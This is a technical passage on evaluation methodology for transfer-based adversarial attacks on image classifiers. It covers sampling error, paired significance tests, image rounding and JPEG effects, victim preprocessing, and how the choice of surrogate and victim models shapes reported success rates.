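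Some researchers select images by the model's confidence. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing whether people notice adversarial changes, starts from the photographs in each class that the victim model classifies most confidently. This probably lowers every attack's success rate.

### Sampling error

Ozbulak and colleagues also drew 1,000 photographs, the usual test size in this field, at random from the full set 10,000 times. In their main text, they report a gap of up to 12.5 points between the lowest and highest transfer rates across draws, although one pair of models in their supplementary tables has a gap of 13.6. Ordinary sampling error accounts for most of this variation.

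If a researcher draws $N$ images at random and a share $p$ of them fool the victim, the standard error and the approximate 95% confidence interval are

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}, \qquad p \pm 1.96 \cdot \mathrm{SE}$$

At a transfer rate of 65%, this gives:

| Images | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.8 points | 65% ± 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | 65% ± 3.0 |
| 5,000 | 0.7 points | 65% ± 1.3 |

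Halving the interval takes four times as many images. Zhao and colleagues used 100 images per attack on a commercial Google service. With that many, a true rate of 65% could easily appear as 57% or 73%.

For PGD in the previous table, the rate is 29.4% and the standard error for 1,000 images is about 1.4 points, so about 95% of random draws should fall within 2.8 points of the average. Among 10,000 draws, the highest and lowest rates usually lie nearly four standard errors from the average, a difference of about 11 points between them, and the actual difference was 11.3. A single random sample is very unlikely to produce either extreme. The much larger differences between low-$Q$ and high-$Q$ photographs are a better reason to worry about selection, because they arise when the selection rule favours one kind of photograph, and a larger sample chosen by the same rule would not remove them.

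Ozbulak and colleagues suggest dropping the photographs with the highest and lowest $Q$, which reduced the gap from 12.5 to 7.6 points. According to the formula, drawing about 2,700 photographs instead of 1,000 would reduce the gap by a similar amount without excluding any kind of photograph.

The simple interval is unreliable for rates close to 0% or 100%. If 1 image in 100 transfers, the interval's lower end is below zero. The Wilson interval, a standard correction, runs from 0.2% to 5.4% in this case. *ARMOR++* (2026), which tests transfer attacks on deepfake detectors, reports Wilson intervals for its success rates.

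Testing on more victim models does not enlarge the sample of images. If 1,000 adversarial images are each tested on 12 victims, the experiment has 12,000 results, but they are not independent, because an easily attacked image tends to fool several victims. A confidence interval that treats them as independent would be too narrow. One remedy is to resample the 1,000 images with replacement, keep all 12 results for each image together, recompute the average, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of those averages form the interval. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026), a robotics study, handles repeated trials of the same scene in this way.

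### The 1,000 images from NIPS 2017

Many papers reuse the 1,000 images in TransferAttack's default set-up instead of drawing a new sample. These images come from a competition at the 2017 NIPS conference (now called NeurIPS). The organizers, at Google Brain, wanted images that entrants had never seen, so that nobody could have fitted a method to them. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) reports that the organizers collected images that were not in any public dataset, labelled them with a pretrained ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand.

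The 1,000 images were the development set, which entrants received at the start. The organizers scored the final entries on 5,000 other images that they kept secret, and Dong and colleagues won both attack tracks on those images with MI-FGSM. Researchers then adopted the development set as their test set.

Papers do not always describe the dataset's origin correctly. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) attributes the images to ILSVRC 2012, the standard ImageNet dataset, which contradicts the organizers' account. The labelling method also matters for transfer rates, because it probably favours images that at least one classifier gets right.

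The 1,000-image set works with any ImageNet model, comes with target labels and keeps computation down. A targeted attack in TransferAttack takes 300 gradient computations per image, or 300,000 for the whole set with one input copy. In TA-Bench, even plain I-FGSM needs 5 million, because it runs 100 steps on 5,000 images with each of ten surrogates. Precedent is another reason to use the set. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) describes it as commonly used in earlier studies, and Wang and colleagues used it for their 2026 benchmark.

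The advantage of sharing one set is that differences between two papers' results cannot come from the photographs. But if these 1,000 images are easier to attack than most, every paper that uses them overstates transfer, and averaging the results of a hundred such papers would not remove the error. *SCOOTER* also objects that some images have watermarks and that all are the same size, though these problems matter more for tests with human viewers.

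Repeated tuning on the same images, which researchers have used since 2017, is a more serious problem. Suppose a researcher tries 20 variants of an attack on the 1,000 images, all with a true transfer rate of 65%, and reports the best result. If the variants' sampling errors were independent, the best result would be about 67.8% on average, 2.8 points too high by luck alone. The real inflation is smaller because variants of one attack mostly succeed on the same images. With a correlation of 0.75 between variants, it would be about 1.4 points, still larger than some of the gaps between published attacks.

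Li and colleagues reduce this risk in TA-Bench by tuning each attack on 500 images that are separate from their 5,000 test images. Competitions can go further by keeping images secret. The *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018) set aside eight groups of 500 images for intermediate rounds and another 500 for the final, and the *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) used 5,000 new images in each of its three stages.

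TA-Bench and the Zhao evaluation both use 5,000 validation photographs, but they select them differently. For TA-Bench, Li and colleagues drew theirs at random from those that every victim classifies correctly, so classes that the models classify more accurately are probably over-represented. Zhao and colleagues took five per class, except in a few classes with too few eligible photographs. Both samples reduce the interval at 65% from ±3.0 to ±1.3 points. But if researchers tune their attacks on these larger sets for years, the sets will develop the same problem as the NIPS set.

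### Comparing two attacks on the same images

Confidence intervals for single rates are a poor way to compare attacks that used the same images. Suppose attack A fools the victim with 650 of 1,000 images and attack B with 680. If the attacks had used separate random samples, the difference would be 3.0 ± 4.1 points, which is compatible with no difference.

Now suppose that they used the same images, with these results:

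| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 620 | 30 |
| A fails | 60 | 290 |

The 910 images on which the attacks agree don't help show which is better. Of the other 90, B alone succeeds on 60 and A alone on 30. McNemar's test treats each of these 90 images as a fair coin toss if the attacks are equally good, in which case a split at least this uneven would occur only about once in 500 experiments. For larger counts, a quick approximation divides the difference between the two counts by the square root of their total, here $(60-30)/\sqrt{90} = 3.16$, and a result above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The confidence interval for the difference in success rates narrows to 3.0 ± 1.9 percentage points, about as precise as a comparison between two separate samples of 5,000 images each.

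Pairing helps because some photographs are easy for both attacks and others are hard for both, and comparing the attacks image by image removes that shared variation. It would help very little if the attacks succeeded on unrelated images. If A alone succeeded on 200 images and B alone on 230, the same 30-image lead would give a test statistic of $30/\sqrt{430} = 1.45$, which is not significant.

A paired test needs the number of images on which only one of the two attacks succeeds, which the two success rates alone don't give. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, two gradient-based attacks called PGN and RAP score 88.7% and 87.8% on VGG-16, a difference of 9 images out of 1,000. Under the uncorrected chi-squared version of McNemar's test, PGN's lead is significant at the 5% level only if the attacks disagree on 21 images or fewer, and the published table doesn't include that count. *ARMOR++*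 applies the exact version of the test where it has results for each image, and does not treat overlapping intervals as a formal test where it lacks them.

Large benchmarks also make many comparisons. Twenty-three attacks form 253 pairs, so if all the attacks were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about 13 "significant" differences by chance. *ARMOR++* adjusts for this with the Holm-Bonferroni method, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows.

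### Randomness in the attack

Results can vary even on the same sample of photographs, because some attacks involve random choices, such as how to resize an image at each step.

Zhao and colleagues ran 23 attacks five times each on 1,000 images, one from each class. Sixteen of the attacks are deterministic, so their results were identical every time. The other seven (the five input-augmentation attacks and two feature-based attacks, AA and FIA) had success rates from 46.4% to 99.3%, with standard deviations across runs of 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points. None of the original papers on the 23 attacks included statistical analysis.

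Small variation between runs shows that a result is repeatable on the images tested, but not that it would hold on others. For example, a deterministic attack with a 65% transfer rate on 1,000 images has no variation between runs, but its 95% confidence interval is still ±3.0 percentage points.

Suppose 500 of 1,000 photographs always transfer, 200 never do, and 300 do so half the time, independently of each other. The average rate is 65%, and repeated runs on these photographs have a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. The standard error of one run on a fresh random sample is 1.5 points, which already includes the attack's randomness, so adding the 0.9 would count it twice. Averaging many runs on the same photographs could reduce the standard error to 1.2 points, but reducing it further would require more photographs.

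This calculation fails if one random choice affects many images together, such as when the code picks one random size for a whole batch. The clearest case is generator attacks, because training a generator usually involves random choices that affect every image it later produces. A researcher can measure the effect of those choices only by training the generator again with different seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices). A finished generator always returns the same output for a given image, so each of the five generator attacks in the Zhao evaluation gave identical results across runs.

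*ARMOR++* runs each method with three seeds and takes the majority result for each image. It bases its interval on the number of images, not three times that number, and reports the variation between seeds separately.

### What to publish

An evaluator can make most of these checks possible by publishing a few small files:

- the file name of every image, as Li and colleagues promise for TA-Bench
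- the selection rule, including any correctness filter, the models it used, and whether the sample was random or balanced by class
- the images used for tuning, which should not overlap with the test images
- the seeds for image selection and for the attack, the number of runs, and the rate in each run
- the result for each image on each victim.

Papers rarely include the result for each image on each model. For one attack on 1,000 images and 13 models, that is 13,000 yes-or-no results, which fit in less than two kilobytes. With these results, anyone could run a paired test against a new attack on the same images, or apply a different correctness filter without repeating the experiment.

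## Resizing, cropping and saving the adversarial image

An attack program outputs floating-point numbers, but a deployed classifier usually receives a file. The attacker therefore rounds the numbers to whole pixel values and saves them in an image format. The victim's software then resizes and crops the picture and rescales its values before passing them to the network. Most of these steps weaken the perturbation, so an experimenter who skips them will usually report too high a transfer rate. The error tends to be small for the large perturbations common in transfer research, but very small perturbations can disappear.

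### Rounding to whole pixel values

Many researchers don't even round the pixel values. Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, found that 88% of 25 papers on adversarial attacks from 2019 computer-vision conferences produced arrays that are not valid images. They point out that a simple check for fractional pixel values would block most of these attacks. They also object to the report on the NIPS 2017 competition, which describes an attacker who can choose the exact floating-point values that enter the model. Attackers can do that with their own copy of a classifier, but a deployed classifier takes image files as input.

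*Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) formalizes the difficulty. A practical system consists of a network and a normalizer $\mathbb{T}$, which converts whole-number pixel values into the real numbers the network takes. The attacker optimizes a real-valued image $v$, converts it to whole numbers with $\mathbb{T}^{-1}$, and submits it. The victim then applies $\mathbb{T}$, but in general $\mathbb{T}(\mathbb{T}^{-1}(v)) \neq v$ because the conversion to whole numbers discards the fractional parts.

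On the 0-to-255 scale, let $x$ be an original pixel value and $u$ the change. Since $x$ is already a whole number,

$$\mathrm{round}(x+u) = x + \mathrm{round}(u)$$

so rounding affects only the perturbation. Rounding to the nearest whole number is not the only option, though. *DMS* (2024) lists two others, always rounding up and truncating, which means dropping the digits after the decimal point. The table compares nearest rounding with truncation for a pixel value of 120.

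| Change made by the attack | Exact value | Change left after nearest rounding | Change left after truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | 120.3 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.3 | 119.7 | 0 | −1 |
| +0.7 | 120.7 | +1 | 0 |
| −3.2 | 116.8 | −3 | −4 |
| +16 | 136 | +16 | +16 |

Truncation shrinks upward changes and enlarges downward ones, so it also darkens the picture slightly.

FGSM changes every value by the same amount, so rounding affects all of them equally. Bonnet and colleagues show that rounding to the nearest level cancels the whole perturbation if $\epsilon$ is below half a level and enlarges it to a full level if $\epsilon$ is between half a level and one level. At 16/255 the change is exactly 16 levels, so rounding has no effect.

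Iterative attacks can produce fractional pixel values. With TransferAttack's ten steps of 1.6 levels, a value that moves at every step ends up 0, 3.2, 6.4, 9.6, 12.8 or 16 levels from where it started, and rounding shifts it by at most 0.4. In TA-Bench, the I-FGSM steps are one level, so the results are whole numbers if the original photograph's values were. Zhao and colleagues give whole-number results as one reason for using the sign of the gradient, but the sign produces them only when the step is a whole number of levels.

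Rounding can also push a perturbation over its budget. BlackboxBench's untargeted limit of 0.03 equals 7.65 levels, so a value that moves by the full limit rounds to a change of 8 levels, or about 0.0314. To keep the saved file within the limit, the attacker can change each value by at most 7 levels.

L2 attacks are more exposed to rounding because they can spread a small perturbation across many values. If every one of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 image changes by just under half a level, the perturbation has an L2 norm of about 0.76 on the 0-to-1 scale, and rounding removes all of it. Changes of varying size partly survive. If they follow a bell curve with a root-mean-square (RMS) size of 0.2 levels (an L2 norm of about 0.30), only about 1.2% of the values change by more than half a level. Rounding increases these changes to a full level and returns the other values to their originals.

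Bonnet and colleagues calculate that rounding shrinks a perturbation in a random direction, on average, if its mean squared change is below 0.08, an RMS of about 0.28 levels. For much larger perturbations, rounding adds about 1/12 to the mean square. TA-Bench's L2 budget of 5 allows an RMS change of about 3.3 levels, so rounding would raise the mean square from 10.8 to 10.9.

### Attacks that stop at the boundary

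Bonnet and colleagues also tested rounding on the 1,000 NIPS images. They attacked ResNet-18 directly with FGSM, I-FGSM, an L2 version of PGD, and CW, looking for the smallest change that fooled the model on each image. Rounding to the nearest level ruined all four attacks, mostly because the changes to pixel values were smaller than one level.

Saving the image can also undo larger changes. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 needed much larger changes, and in one example, a picture of a street sign, the RMS change was about 7 levels. Rounding should barely matter at that size, yet the saved picture went back to its correct label. This is probably because a search for the smallest successful change stops just past the decision boundary, where a slight error in the wrong direction is enough to undo it.

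Transfer attacks with a fixed budget usually continue after they fool the surrogate, so rounding should rarely undo their success on it. Some images will lie close to the victim's decision boundary, and rounding could push these either way, but at 16/255 the net effect on the transfer rate is probably tiny.

Attackers can also use gradients to decide how to round each value. Bonnet and colleagues choose between the whole number above and the one below by weighing the size of the change against its effect on the classifier's loss, which they estimate from the gradient. Finding the right trade-off takes at most 18 runs of the network per image, and the resulting images do almost as well as the unrounded ones. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) allows more than two candidates per value. *DMS* also uses the gradient to choose whether to round up or down. These methods need gradients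 from the model under attack. A transfer attacker would have to use the surrogate's gradients instead, and the gain might not carry over to the victim.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced CW, already reported success rates only after rounding pixel values. Where rounding weakened an attack, the paper repaired it by changing one pixel value at a time. It also noted that rounding rarely matters for FGSM with a budget of 0.1, or about 25 levels.

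### PNG and JPEG files

Wang and colleagues recommend saving adversarial images in a standard format, such as PNG or JPEG, before measuring transfer, because attackers usually submit saved images. This is sensible, and it also catches code that produces invalid pixel values. The choice of format matters, however. PNG is lossless, so saving to an ordinary 8-bit PNG file only rounds the pixel values. JPEG compression also discards some of the image, and how much depends on a quality setting.

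JPEG divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step, with larger steps for most of the finer patterns. At quality 50, the steps in the standard brightness table range from 10 to 121.

Suppose an attacker adds $\pm\epsilon$ with random signs to a plain mid-grey block. The perturbation spreads evenly over the 64 patterns, each typically with a strength of about $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is one level, almost no pattern reaches a strength of 5, half the smallest step, so JPEG erases the whole perturbation. If $\epsilon$ is 16 levels, many of the coarse patterns survive, but the finest almost never do because they need a strength of about 50 or more. At quality 95, the steps are only about a tenth as large, and most of the 16-level perturbation survives.

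*A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) found that compression often restored the correct label after small FGSM perturbations but not after larger ones. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) tested FGSM and I-FGSM and attributed the benefit of compression mainly to the loss of fine detail. JPEG2000, a later format, countered the attacks better than JPEG, especially at high compression.

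These experiments are older than most of the attacks in current benchmarks, so they don't show how many points a modern attack loses at 16/255. The loss probably differs between attacks. Zhao and colleagues describe the perturbations from generator attacks as low-frequency (varying smoothly across the image) and those from momentum and input-augmentation attacks as high-frequency. If they are right, JPEG should weaken generator attacks less, and saving every image as a JPEG could change the ranking. A paper that follows Wang and colleagues' advice should therefore give the format, the quality setting and the victim's accuracy on clean images saved in the same way.

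### The victim's own resize and crop

When a standard ResNet-50 victim enlarges a 224-pixel image to 256 pixels and crops it back to 224, it keeps only the central 196 by 196 pixels of the attacker's image. This discards 23% of the perturbed area.

Enlarging the image weakens the remaining perturbation. Bilinear interpolation computes each new pixel as a weighted average of up to four old ones. A new pixel halfway between two neighbours therefore changes by 16 levels if both changed by +16, but doesn't change if one changed by +16 and the other by −16. This is why smooth perturbations survive resizing better than noisy ones. If each pixel value changes by +16 or −16 at random, enlarging the image from 224 to 256 pixels reduces the RMS change from 16 levels to about 10.6.

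Li and colleagues made I-FGSM images on ResNet-50 with a budget of 8/255 and tested the same images on their victim models with and without each victim's default preprocessing. Restoring the preprocessing raised the victims' average accuracy from 86.16% to 87.79%. They report similar results for other surrogates and attacks.

Li and colleagues ran the test because earlier papers had skipped some or all of this preprocessing. They report that the papers that introduced SI, VT and Admix fed adversarial images directly into the victim models, while those that introduced FIA and NAA only resized the images to the victim's input size. Li and colleagues argue that both practices make models look more vulnerable than they are in deployment.

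The success rate, calculated from accuracy, fell by only 1.63 percentage points, from 13.84% to 12.21%. But that is about 12% of the apparent successes, and more than the 0.9-point gap between PGN and RAP on VGG-16 in the TransferAttack benchmark. If every attack in a table goes through the same pipeline, the ranking will probably change little. It is riskier to compare results from two papers when only one preprocesses its images.

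Some of the 1.63 points may not come from the attack. Li and colleagues selected photographs that every victim classifies correctly, presumably with its default pipeline. Without that pipeline, a victim might misclassify some of the clean photographs. If it misclassified 1% of them, most of those errors would probably remain under attack and account for more than half of the difference. Measuring clean accuracy with and without the default pipeline would show whether this happened. The average also covers victims with different pipelines, so the effect on any one of them could be larger or smaller.

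Since attackers cannot copy a pipeline they don't know, Li and colleagues advise them to resize images to the surrogate's default input size without cropping. If the surrogate cropped the image, the pixels outside the crop would have no gradient, so the attack would leave them unchanged even though the victim might use them.

The last step, normalization, usually subtracts a constant from each colour channel and divides by another. This loses almost no information, but it can lead the experimenter to set the wrong perturbation budget. Some networks take values from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1. On that scale, a limit of 16/255 allows a change of only 8 pixel levels, so the experimenter has to double the limit to match the usual protocol.

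### Preprocessing as a defence

Unlike Li and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues left adversarial images unprocessed in their main tests and tested preprocessing separately as a defence. Zhao and colleagues' results for undefended models are therefore somewhat too high by Li and colleagues' standard.

Two of the defences resemble ordinary image handling. Bit-depth reduction (BDR) keeps only 2 bits, or four values, per colour channel. Resizing and padding (R&P) enlarges the image by a random amount up to 10% and adds a border of zeros. The table compares success rates on two undefended victims with those on the defended models.

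| Attack | Made on | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | BDR | R&P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | ResNet-50 | 79.6% | 72.7% | 100.0% | 98.2% |
| MI | ResNet-50 | 85.7% | 78.1% | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| AA | ResNet-50 | 61.8% | 64.1% | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| GAP | ResNet-152 | 82.1% | 87.4% | 85.1% | 83.5% |

PGD appears to work better against the defences than against undefended models. Reducing an image to four values per channel is unlikely to help an attack that much. The more likely explanation is that the network behind the two defences is the surrogate itself. The defences use ResNet backbones, and GAP, whose generator was trained against ResNet-152 and not ResNet-50, shows no such jump. (The defended models also misclassify 10.9% and 5.9% of clean images, but that is too few to explain PGD's results.)

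These columns are therefore probably close to white-box results for attacks made on ResNet-50. They show that mild preprocessing rarely protects a model from an image optimized on that model, at least at 16/255. They don't measure how much preprocessing reduces transfer to a different model, which an experimenter could test by putting R&P in front of DenseNet-121 and comparing the result with PGD's 79.6%.

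*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) has a similar set-up but describes it explicitly. It makes adversarial images by attacking a ResNet-50, then tests cropping, bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression on a ResNet-50, and calls this "gray-box". Its cropping defence averages predictions over 30 crops of 90 by 90 pixels, which makes it far stronger than an ordinary centre crop.

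Even tiny resizes have sometimes had large effects. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017), which introduced R&P, reports that enlarging images from 330 to 331 pixels destroyed the transferability of single-step and iterative attacks. Perturbation size may explain the contrast with PGD's 98.2%, since Zhao and colleagues note that preprocessing defences had worked against white-box attacks with much smaller perturbations. Resizing by one pixel can undo a fragile perturbation but have little effect on one of 16 levels.

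### Low-precision images and low-precision models

"Quantization" can mean rounding an image's pixel values or storing a model's weights or intermediate values with fewer bits. Rounding an image changes only that input, while quantizing the weights changes the model's decision boundaries and so creates a different victim model. A paper that reports transfer "after quantization" needs to specify whether the image or the model was quantized.

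*TREND* (2020) tests these cases separately on CIFAR-10. One set of models has quantized weights or activations, and another takes input images with 1 to 8 bits per channel. Attacks rarely transferred to the models with 1-bit or 2-bit inputs. Images transferred much more easily from a 2-bit model to other models than the other way round.

With 2 bits, a pixel value can only be 0, 85, 170 or 255. If pixel values were spread evenly, an upward change of 16 levels would move only about 19% of them to the next value, but those would jump by 85 levels. Coarse inputs therefore remove most small changes and greatly enlarge the rest, so they don't guarantee protection. *TREND* also trained its models on low-bit images, whereas the ordinary rounding of a saved file involves no such training.

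### Inputs of 299 and 224 pixels

Inception-v3 normally takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, while most other common ImageNet models take 224 by 224. If the attacker shrinks a 299-pixel photograph to 224 pixels before perturbing it, as Wang and colleagues do, the perturbation reaches a 224-pixel victim intact, apart from any later preprocessing. If the attacker perturbs the larger image and the victim shrinks it, the resizing averages neighbouring changes together.

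The software also matters, because some libraries average over a wider area when they shrink an image, to avoid jagged artefacts, and others do not. For a random pattern of ±16 levels, shrinking from 299 to 224 pixels leaves an RMS change of about 8 levels with the wider average and nearly 11 without it. Two experimenters who both report "bilinear resizing" could therefore test perturbations of different strengths.

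Zhao and colleagues generate 224-pixel images with the ResNet-50 surrogate but list 299 pixels as the size for Inception-v3, and they do not explain how they handle the difference. Li and colleagues note that many CNNs accept images of various sizes, so an experimenter could enlarge the adversarial image or feed it in unchanged. Enlarging it would blur the perturbation, while leaving it unchanged would show the network objects at an unusual scale.

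This makes Inception-v3's apparent robustness harder to interpret. PGD fools it on 43.6% of images, compared with 79.6% for DenseNet-121. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Inception's relatively complex architecture may be the reason, but the different input size could also contribute. Testing the same images on Inception-v3 at both sizes, and measuring its clean accuracy at each, would show how much the resizing matters.

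### Resizing during the attack

DI's random resizing favours perturbations that still work after the image changes size, which partly prepares them for the victim's preprocessing. TI may help in a similar way, since a perturbation that still works after a shift of a few pixels should be less sensitive to how the victim aligns the image.

The match is imperfect because DI, in the Zhao evaluation, enlarges images by up to 10% and pads the edges, whereas the standard ResNet-50 pipeline enlarges a 224-pixel image by 14% and cuts the edges off. The R&P defence uses the same range as DI, which gives DI an advantage against it. DI succeeds on 100.0% of images against R&P, but PGD already succeeds on 98.2%, which leaves almost no room for the advantage to show in the table.

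When Zhao and colleagues fed adversarial images to DenseNet-121 without any preprocessing, PGD had a success rate of 79.6% and DI had 99.0%, so anticipating the victim's pipeline cannot be the only reason DI works. They attribute its strength to the variety of inputs it creates, which keeps the perturbation from fitting one surrogate too closely. To separate the two benefits, an experimenter could run PGD and DI on the same victim with and without its normal resize and crop. If DI lost fewer successes than PGD when the preprocessing was restored, the difference would roughly measure how much DI gains from anticipating it.

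## Choosing surrogate and victim models

The choice of victim models can make the same attack look strong or weak. For TA-Bench, Li and colleagues ran GAPF, a generator attack trained on ResNet-152, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. It cut accuracy to 7.22% on ResNet-50, a shallower network from the same family, but only to 85.76% on ViT-B, a standard vision transformer.

The table below averages their results over groups of victims, with lower accuracy meaning a stronger attack. BIA and CDA are also generator attacks. The last row is an iterative baseline that combines several input augmentations with momentum.

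| Attack | ResNet-50, VGG-19, Inception-v3 | EfficientNetV2-M, ConvNeXt-B | Four transformers | All ten victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAPF | 9.3% | 53.5% | 81.2% | 52.9% |
| BIA | 26.3% | 81.2% | 91.0% | 68.2% |
| CDA | 41.3% | 75.3% | 86.1% | 70.0% |
| Combined baseline | 6.8% | 30.8% | 45.8% | 31.1% |

BIA beats CDA by 15 points on the three older CNNs but loses by 5 on the transformers. GAPF trails the baseline by only 2.5 points on the older CNNs and beats it on VGG-19 alone (6.20% against 7.14%), but it trails by 35 points on the transformers. The label "CNN" is also too broad, since the two newer CNNs resist GAPF far better than the older ones.

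An overall average therefore depends on how many models of each kind are in the panel. With three older CNNs for every transformer, GAPF would leave an average accuracy of about 27%, and with the proportions reversed, about 63%. An attacker rarely knows how common each architecture is among deployed systems, so a separate average for each family is more useful than one overall figure.

The TransferAttack benchmark has a similar example, with a ResNet-50 surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16/255. Wang and colleagues tested VMI-FGSM, which adds variance tuning to MI-FGSM, and a patch-wise attack called PI-FGSM. Their average success rates are close on the three CNN victims, at 65.0% for VMI-FGSM and 64.0% for PI-FGSM, but differ widely on the four transformers, at 46.7% and 19.8%.

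A panel of victim models can also be too easy to attack. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, point out that almost all attacks approach 100% success against ordinary models when the budget is large enough, which makes it hard to see which attack is better. They recommend harder tests, such as targeted attacks, smaller budgets and robust victims. But victims that are very hard to attack can also make attacks hard to tell apart. When Li and colleagues attacked three robust models using plain I-FGSM as the basic procedure, nearly every attack left the models' average accuracy between 94% and 97%.

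### Averages over surrogates and victims

TA-Bench uses ten models as both surrogates and victims: five CNNs, four transformers and MLP-Mixer, which is neither. With that many surrogates, Li and colleagues need to average twice. Let $V$ be the set of ten models and $\mathrm{Acc}_v(s)$ the accuracy of victim $v$ on images made on surrogate $s$. The average accuracy (AA) for one surrogate is

$$\mathrm{AA}(s) = \frac{1}{|V|-1}\sum_{v \in V,\; v \neq s} \mathrm{Acc}_v(s)$$

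Three further measures summarize AA over the surrogates:

$$\mathrm{AAA} = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{s \in V} \mathrm{AA}(s), \qquad \mathrm{WAA} = \max_{s}\, \mathrm{AA}(s), \qquad \mathrm{BAA} = \min_{s}\, \mathrm{AA}(s)$$

AAA is the average AA, WAA is the highest accuracy (worst for the attacker), and BAA is the lowest (best for the attacker).

Two attacks can rank differently by mean and by worst case. The next table shows results at 16/255 for the combined baseline and for ILA++, which adds a loss on one of the surrogate's middle layers.

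| Surrogate | Baseline | ILA++ |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 13.16% | 9.11% |
| Inception-v3 | 34.86% | 26.84% |
| Swin-B | 27.66% | 38.84% |
| Mean of the other seven | 21.66% | 15.81% |
| **AAA** | 22.73% | 18.54% |
| **BAA** | 13.16% | 9.11% |
| **WAA** | 34.86% | 38.84% |

ILA++ beats the baseline on AAA and BAA but does worse on WAA, entirely because of one surrogate, the transformer Swin-B. It beats the baseline on each of the other nine surrogates, and without Swin-B its WAA would be 26.84%, well below the baseline's.

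The right measure depends on how the attacker chooses a surrogate. AAA describes an attacker who picks at random, and BAA describes one who happens to pick the best. WAA is a poor measure of the threat, because an attacker who knows that ILA++ fails on Swin-B will avoid that combination. WAA is more useful for checking a paper's claim that a method works with any architecture.

None of these measures shows the worst victim. AA averages over victims first, so an attack that breaks half the victims and barely affects the rest can get the same AA as one that works moderately well on all of them.

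Some attacks cannot run on every surrogate, which distorts comparisons between attacks. PNA, an attack designed for transformers, has the lowest WAA in the 8/255 results, at 31.50%. The baseline's WAA is 58.62%, but that figure comes from Inception-v3, on which PNA cannot run. On the four surrogates PNA can use, the baseline's worst result is 45.24%, which cuts PNA's lead from 27.12 to 13.74 percentage points.

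Each surrogate is also tested on a slightly different set of victims, because AA leaves out the surrogate itself. Li and colleagues recommend transformers as surrogates. As part of their evidence, they report that SGM, which favours gradients through skip connections, leaves victims at 28.80% average accuracy when the adversarial examples are made on ViT-B and 31.97% when they are made on ResNet-50. On the eight victims that both surrogates attacked, the averages are 28.65% and 29.93%, so the gap shrinks from 3.2 points to 1.3. ResNet-50 is also far better against VGG-19, leaving it at 2.72% accuracy compared with 28.32% for ViT-B. The recommendation makes sense for a mixed set of victims, but it would be wrong for the older CNNs that many papers test.

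### Tuning on the reported victims

Most attacks have hyperparameters, such as the layer used in a feature-based loss. If researchers tune these on the same victim models they report results on, they use information that a transfer attacker doesn't have. Separate tuning images, which TA-Bench has, don't solve this, because hyperparameters can suit a particular set of models as well as a particular set of images.

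Li and colleagues used the same ten models for tuning and for their main results, but they repeated the tests on 15 other victims (seven CNNs and eight transformers) without retuning. The first four rows below are averages over all ten surrogates, and the last three each use one surrogate.

| Attack | Accuracy of tuning victims | Accuracy of 15 new victims |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 91.58% | 93.36% |
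| NAA, added to I-FGSM | 72.65% | 79.27% |
| Combined baseline | 42.42% | 52.65% |
| ILA++, added to the baseline | 41.50% | 52.96% |
| MoreBayesian on ResNet-50, added to the baseline | 27.09% | 47.13% |
| SE on DeiT-B, added to the baseline | 18.61% | 36.42% |
| LinBP on ConvNeXt-B, added to the baseline | 18.81% | 30.81% |

The main conclusions did not change. Among attacks that change the loss or gradient computation, NAA was still the best when added to plain I-FGSM. When added to the stronger baseline, MoreBayesian, which fine-tunes the surrogate and attacks several variants of it, still beat the other methods that retrain a surrogate. The best surrogates were again ConvNeXt-B and three transformers.

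Close rankings on the tuning victims did not hold on the new victims. SE, an attack for transformers, had the best single result on the tuning victims, 0.2 points ahead of LinBP, which changes how the surrogate computes gradients. On the new victims, LinBP was 5.6 points ahead of SE. ILA++ beat the baseline by 0.9 points on the tuning victims but fell 0.3 points below it on the new ones.

Every attack in the table did worse on the new victims, but tuning is probably not the main reason. Even I-FGSM, which has almost nothing to tune, lost 1.8 points, so the new victims seem to be harder. MoreBayesian lost 20.0 points, while the baseline, which uses an ordinary ResNet-50 as its surrogate, lost 16.7. The 3.3-point difference is a rough estimate of what tuning might have added, though Li and colleagues had also chosen the baseline's combination of augmentations on the original ten models.

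At least five of the new victims, including ViT-L and ConvNeXt V2-L, are larger or later versions of models in the tuning panel. A stricter test would hold out whole families by tuning on CNNs and reporting on transformers, then doing the reverse.

### One architecture name, several models

The name "ResNet-50" specifies a network's architecture but not its trained weights, so two papers can both list it as a victim and still attack different models. Wang and colleagues warn about this problem in torchvision, PyTorch's image-model library. Its newer ResNet weights were trained with stronger data augmentation and are more robust, so an attack's transfer rate could be lower in the second of two papers only because the second used the newer weights.

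Wang and colleagues recommend loading the newer weights with `weights="DEFAULT"`, which avoids testing on needlessly weak victims. This setting loads whichever weights are marked as best in the installed version of the library, and these can change between versions. A paper should therefore also give the exact name of the weights and the library version, for both the victim and the surrogate. New surrogate weights change the gradients used by the attack.

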